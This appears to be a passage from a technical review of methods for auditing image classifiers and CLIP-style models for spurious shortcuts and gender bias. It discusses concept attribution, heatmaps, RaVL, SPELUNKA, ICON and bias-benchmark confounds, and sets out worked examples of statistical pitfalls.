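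TCAV, the concept method they tested, needs example images of each concept. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the model's activations, then measures how a class score changes as the activations move in the direction of that classifier's weights. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, including the wrist and finger joints.

TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but it missed reliance on the blur even then. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they couldn't statistically distinguish a spurious model's scores from a normal model's. An auditor who tests only a sensible list of medical concepts could therefore approve a classifier that relies on a hospital tag.

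ACE, a related method, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

A heatmap that highlighted a planted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, with 1 as a perfect match. On tagged hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for spurious models, but they still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models, which ignored the tag. On dog images, the scores for normal models were 0.73 to 0.81. For blur, two appendix tables apparently report the same comparison but give different scores for spurious models on hand X-rays, 0.13 to 0.21 in one and 0.49 to 0.92 in the other.

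In another experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
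| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, explanations only made people more cautious, lowering the model's rating from 4 to 3.

### Planted shortcuts in models like CLIP

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *RaVL*, using 654 fine-tuned CLIP-style models. In some training sets, a red rectangle appeared with one digit or item of clothing, and in others, two things appeared together in everyday photos.

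RaVL cuts test images into regions and groups similar regions using the model's embeddings. It keeps groups that often contain the region most similar to the model's wrong answer, then ranks them by how much accuracy differs between images with and without them. On average, 61.8% of its top ten results matched the planted cue, compared with 21.2% for a random ranking. Four earlier methods scored 17.1% to 20.1%, all below the random ranking. In the 168 settings with the strongest correlations, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best earlier method reached 42.0%.

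This is much better than the 2022 results, but RaVL needs labelled images on which the shortcut causes mistakes. It also looks for cues in particular regions, so a colour cast over the whole image would probably be harder to find.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) audits a model's search results without class labels. It captions every image in a collection, extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and checks which ones are unusually common or rare among the top results. To test it, the researchers turned a random half of a set of television photos grey and searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. SPELUNKA correctly ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. After the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey photos were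 about as common in the results as in the collection.

CLIP's training was unchanged, so the association between colour and "expensive" was already there, but it was easy to find because half the photos were grey. SPELUNKA ignores anything mentioned fewer than ten times, and it can't find a cue that the captions never mention.

Parent and colleagues also prove that a biased captioner won't, on average, reverse the direction of a finding:

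measured difference = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

The proof assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. Suppose half the people in a collection smile, and the captioner mentions 90% of smiles in bright photos but only 50% in dark ones. If half the photos are bright and CLIP ranks those first, "smiling" appears in 45% of the top captions and 35% of all captions, although smiles are equally common in bright and dark photos.

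*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted coloured blocks in the training images of a series of classifiers, at rates from 0% to 100%. Across the series, the average size of its concept attributions correlated with an accuracy gap, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. This supports the attribution method, but an auditor usually has one finished model and no such series to compare it with.

### Concepts that only look important

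An audit can also raise a false alarm when the right concept is on its list. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a conventional skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact. They then audited it on images where the artifact became increasingly common among melanomas. A linear probe assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, although the classifier had never learned to use it. This can happen because activations that encode melanoma also help predict anything that accompanies melanoma in the audit images. Two methods based on concept directions, like TCAV, raised the same false alarm.

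ICON jointly divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the label, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It gave the unlearned artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. In classifiers trained with the artifact in up to 90% of melanomas, its share of the final output rose to 43%.

ICON also reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can help an auditor notice that a concept is missing from the list. But this measure doesn't identify the missing concept, and a large unexplained share can also mean that the model encodes a listed concept in a way a linear method can't capture. Assigning shared variation to the strongest concept might also hide a weaker shortcut that the model uses.

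Deleting a concept can miss a shortcut too if other concepts carry the same information, as CLIP's scores for bird parts did for backgrounds.

### Gender-bias scores that change with the background

A successful intervention can still be misleading if the bias score measures more than bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four sets of real photos used to measure gender bias. In gender-balanced samples, a classifier given only a list of detected objects predicted the person's gender with 71% to 81% accuracy, and one given only the background was 58% to 66% accurate. A model that responds to objects or backgrounds can therefore treat photos of men and women differently without responding to gender itself.

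The researchers masked 10% of the detected objects or slightly blurred the background, without changing the models. People still identified the gender correctly at least 99.5% of the time when tested on heavily edited photos.

For assistants, the bias score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women on questions such as whether the person is selfish. For CLIP, it is MaxSkew among the top 1,000 photos, multiplied by 100. In both cases, a value further from zero means more measured bias.

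| Model and photos | Original | 10% of objects masked | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | −0.92 | −1.19 | −2.53 |
| InternVL2.5, MIAP | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, FACET | 15.98 | 12.73 | 17.16 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, PHASE | 18.03 | 15.81 | 24.95 |

Hirota and colleagues report that such small edits shifted scores by up to 175% in assistants and 43% in CLIP-type models. Both maximums come from blurring, in the first and last rows. Masking 10% of objects shifted scores by at most 49% and 22%, respectively. The 175% figure overstates the practical effect, because the gap in "yes" answers grew by only 1.6 percentage points.

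Still, masking a few objects lowered CLIP's measured bias on FACET by 3.25 points, or about a fifth. That is larger than the drop in gender skew in five of the six models in the head-pruning study. The comparison is loose because that study ranked photos of faces, which show less of the surroundings.

A debiasing method could produce a misleading improvement. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of saying that a person can cook, plus 20 points if the photo shows a kitchen and 5 points if the person is a woman. Kitchens appear in 70% of the women's photos and 30% of the men's. The table compares two possible edits to the model.

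| | Women: "yes" (%) | Men: "yes" (%) | Gap | Gap without kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 69 | 56 | 13 | 5 |
| Kitchen effect halved | 62 | 53 | 9 | 5 |
| Gender effect removed | 64 | 56 | 8 | 0 |

On the original photos, both edits seem to reduce gender bias by similar amounts, but the first leaves the effect of gender untouched. Hiding the kitchens reveals this difference. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when photos are altered this way, which would help here if researchers measured that change both before and after debiasing.

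However, their conclusion that current scores reflect spurious features "rather than actual gender bias" goes too far. In all 20 combinations of CLIP-type model and dataset, slight blurring raised the average skew and masking 10% of objects lowered it. If backgrounds were simply inflating the scores, blurring should have lowered them. Blurring may raise skew by making the person stand out more. Masking may lower it by removing gendered objects, or the black patches may just disrupt the ranking. Masking equally large areas without objects would help distinguish these two explanations for the drop.

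### Damage that lowers a bias score

Ablation can lower measured bias by making a model worse. Suppose 70 of CLIP's top 100 results for "doctor" are men, in a collection with equal numbers of men and women. An ablation then damages the ranking, and random photos take half of those places. The top 100 now contains about 60 men, 35 from the original results and 25 from the random photos. Measured bias has fallen, although the ablated component may have had nothing to do with gender.

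Comparing the result with random ablations guards against this only if the random ablations do similar damage. Matching heads by layer, as the FACET audit did, helps. A better control would use random components whose removal lowers accuracy on an unrelated task by about as much as the original ablation does. If removing those also reduces the number of men to 60, the result is not evidence of an effect specific to gender.

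### Edits that change more than the concept

Editing the image has a similar weakness. Suppose an image generator changes a male doctor in a photo to a woman, and CLIP's probability of "nurse" rises by 20 points. The generator may also have softened the lighting or blurred the stethoscope, and either change could have contributed to the rise. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing partly because it can change several attributes at once.

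*Concept Regions Matter* compares the same photo before and after editing its background, and Dreyer and colleagues did the same with colour in skin-lesion photos. This avoids the differences between separate photos, but the result still includes every side effect of the edit. A second edit that leaves the concept unchanged can measure those side effects. Suppose changing a male doctor's gender in a photo raises the score for "nurse" by 20 points. If regenerating his face without changing his gender raises it by 12, only about 8 of the 20 points can be credited to gender.

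### Choosing and testing on the same images

Searching through many components can produce an apparent success by chance. Suppose none of 100 attention heads affects gender bias, but ablating any of them shifts the measured score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 100 will typically seem to lower the score by about 0.025, but its expected effect on new images is zero. The thresholds in the FACET audit carry this risk because they were tuned on the same photos as the reported results.

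Testing on held-out images removes this advantage. Splitting one dataset in half may not be enough, though, because both halves share the same correlations, so a separate dataset is a stronger test. For example, if most female doctors in a dataset wear scrubs, a head that responds to scrubs will look like a gender head in both halves.

Parent and colleagues searched FairFace for "person" and checked the associations they found by repeating the search on UTKFace, another set of photos of people. Of 15 associations, 14 kept the same direction. If the directions were independent coin flips, at least 14 would match about once in 2,000 tries. But the associations aren't independent, since several involve the same model and related descriptions. Keeping the same direction is also a lenient standard. For one CLIP model, shirts were over-represented in the top results by 6.1 percentage points on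 FairFace but only 0.4 on UTKFace, and this still counted as agreement.
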